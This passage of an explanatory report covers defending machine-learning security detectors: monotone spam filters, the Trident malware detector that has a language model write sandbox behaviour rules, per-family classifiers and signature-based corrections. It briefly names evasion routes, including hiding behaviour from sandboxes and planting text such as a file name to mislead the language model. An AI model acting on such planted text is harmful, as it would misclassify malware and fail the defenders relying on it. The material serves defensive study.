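| Your invoice for the bank transfer. Regards | Honest | −1.9 | 0.4 |
| The transfer is urgent. Regards | Honest | −0.1 | 1.4 |

With the threshold at 0, the monotone filter catches the spam with the added words but also flags both legitimate messages. Raising the threshold to 1.0 lets the invoice through, but it also lets "You have won a prize" through and still blocks the other legitimate message. Refitting the weights might improve this trade-off, but an ordinary word could never lower a message's spam score.

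In return, the defender gets a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. A spammer who has the formula still cannot lower the score by adding words. Likewise, a monotone classifier with DREBIN's features would not have given Android malware a lower score after Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted harmless code into it, because their attack only added features.

The guarantee holds only if adding content cannot lower a feature's value. For example, padding a file lowers the share of its bytes that look encrypted, so a monotone detector should count those bytes instead of measuring their share. The guarantee does not cover removing or replacing content, which is why "pr1ze" still evades the detector.

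Better features can make replacement harder. To detect comment spam on social media, Kantchelian's thesis proposes measuring how repetitive the text is by how well it compresses. Respelling words has little effect on this measure. On tens of millions of comments, its precision (the share of flagged comments that were really spam) was 15 percentage points higher than an existing detection system's. To evade it, a spammer would have to write more varied text, which takes more work than changing a letter.

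### Detecting what a program does

Malware authors can repack a program in seconds, but changing what it does may stop it from working. *Trident* describes a detector that uses this difference. It runs each Windows file in a sandbox and gives a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the report of what happened.

The model was not reliable enough on its own. In a test on 1,000 reports, it detected 96.2% of malware but wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless files. One of these harmless files had changed the computer's proxy settings, which the model classed as suspicious. When the researchers had the model write a rule for that behaviour, the rule matched 158 of 7,006 harmless files, so they could reject the rule.

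They therefore used the language model mainly to write rules. It wrote 13,998 rules from 4,307 malware samples, and the researchers kept the 8,648 that worked and matched none of the 7,006 harmless files. They grouped rules with similar names, since these tended to describe the same behaviour. A file that matches no rule counts as harmless, and one that matches more than six groups counts as malicious. The language model decides the cases in between.

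The full system, Trident, takes a majority vote among these rules, the language model and a classifier that reads the file without running it. The researchers built it from files dated up to September 2019 and tested it on the following 12 months:

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on unexecuted files | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| The same classifier, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
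| Behaviour rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Rules, with the language model for uncertain cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The rules remained effective over time. By the last month, the classifier that analysed unexecuted files missed 15.3% of malware from families in its training data, while the rules combined with the language model missed 3.4%. Trident needed no new labels and did better than monthly retraining.

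The language model is much newer than the test data, so its training data may have included some of the malware. To check, the researchers generated rules from malware first seen in 2026 and tested them on 589 other samples from that year. The rules caught 93.9%, about the same as before. The researchers had no new harmless files, so this test does not show how many false alarms the new rules would cause.

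Running every file takes a lot of computing. A sandbox run can take five minutes or more, and *Trident* cites Microsoft's report that it blocked 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025. At five minutes each, that many files would keep more than 15,000 sandboxes busy around the clock. A company would have to classify the easy files with faster methods first.

### Can malware imitate harmless behaviour?

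The malware in Trident's main test dates from 2020 or earlier, so nobody had written it to evade Trident. The results show that behaviour drifted less than the files' static features, but they don't show whether this would hold if attackers had to evade a detector that monitors behaviour.

Wagner and Soto's attack showed that an intruder can hide harmful system calls among normal ones, and *Tarallo* attacks newer detectors that examine the same kind of data. Adding harmless actions should work less well against Trident's rules. If a rule matches because a program installs itself to start with Windows, also opening ten ordinary files will not undo the match. Extra actions generally can't undo a match, although they might if the rule also requires that something be absent. An attacker would have to find another way to do the same harm, or hide it.

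Hiding harmful behaviour from the sandbox is often easier. Most of the malware that the rules missed had very short behaviour reports. Some programs had probably detected the sandbox and done nothing harmful there, and others had crashed. This also weakens the vote, because the rules and the language model both rely on the sandbox report. If a program does nothing harmful in the sandbox, both may label it harmless and outvote the classifier that analyses the file itself. An attacker might also try to mislead the language model with text that ends up in the report, such as a file name.

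Classifiers trained on behaviour can pick up accidental cues too. *Trident* cites a study of a sandbox dataset in which the word "Spotify" appeared in 3% of the samples, all of them malware. A classifier trained on these data could learn to treat the word as a sign of malware. *Trident* suggests that a language model would avoid this mistake because it has general knowledge about Spotify, and offers this as a reason why its rules aged well.

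### One classifier for each attack family

In 2013, Kantchelian and colleagues proposed organising a detector so that changes in one attack campaign have little effect on the rest. According to Baqazi's slides, they suggested training a separate classifier for each malware family and combining the results. Each classifier can learn to separate its family from harmless files only, or from harmless files and all other families.

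Suppose a company receives prize spam and fake invoices. A single filter gives the word "invoice" one weight. If prize spammers start using the word and the defender retrains the filter, the new weight also changes the scores of fake and real invoices. If each kind of spam has its own filter, the defender can retrain the prize filter without changing the invoice filter.

Separate filters also limit some kinds of poisoning. If each filter learns from its own family of spam and from harmless mail, misleading samples placed among the prize spam would affect only the prize filter. Samples planted among the harmless mail could still affect every filter.

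The defender needs labels for families as well as for harm, and a new family has no classifier until somebody recognises it. False alarms can also add up across classifiers. If each of 50 classifiers has a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the system flags anything that any of them flags, the overall rate could reach 5%. The slides report experiments on time-ordered testing, but none in which an attacker adapts to separate classifiers, so the case for this design rests mainly on reasoning.

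### Signatures as quick corrections

Kantchelian and colleagues also wanted detectors to be responsive, meaning that the system should obey an analyst's correction at once. Ordinary training does not ensure this. One corrected example among millions hardly changes a model, and forcing a model to fit every training label can make it worse on new data, especially if some labels are wrong. The slides describe a simple solution, which is to put a blacklist and a whitelist around the learned model:

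- If an analyst has marked the input as harmful, block it.
- If an analyst has marked it as harmless, accept it.
- Otherwise, use the model's verdict.

A blacklist is a set of signatures, and it can correct a filter's mistake without affecting other messages. The six-word filter gives the spam with three added words a score of −0.1. A defender could catch it by raising the filter's constant from −1.1 to −0.9, which brings the score to 0.1. But a message containing "urgent" and none of the other five words also scores −0.1, so the filter would start to block every legitimate message of that kind. A signature for the spam's exact text would block only that message.

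The spammer can evade the signature by changing a word, so the defender should also label the message and add it to the training data. The signature blocks further copies until the model is retrained, and the retrained model may also catch reworded versions. Once the new model reliably flags the original message, the defender can keep the signature as a quick first check or delete it.

A whitelist corrects false alarms in the same way. It should use exact hashes wherever possible, because an attacker could exploit a loose rule for harmless files. If the defender accepted every message containing "Invoice to follow after our meeting", spammers could get through by including that phrase.

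Broader rules need testing before use. None of Trident's rules matched any of the 7,006 harmless training files, but together they flagged 1.6% of harmless files in later months. A defender who adds thousands of quick corrections therefore has to measure their combined false positive rate on recent harmless data and remove the rules responsible for false alarms.

Commercial products already combine these methods. Avast's *Learning Framework For Detection of Novel Malware* (2021) describes a service that received tens of thousands of unfamiliar suspicious programs from users every day. It classified them using learned classifiers, hand-written rules, outside intelligence and the reputation of a file's components. Before Avast added a classifier that reads analysis reports, about 20% of the files got no conclusive verdict. The system analysed those files again later, when its other classifiers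 had learned from more files.
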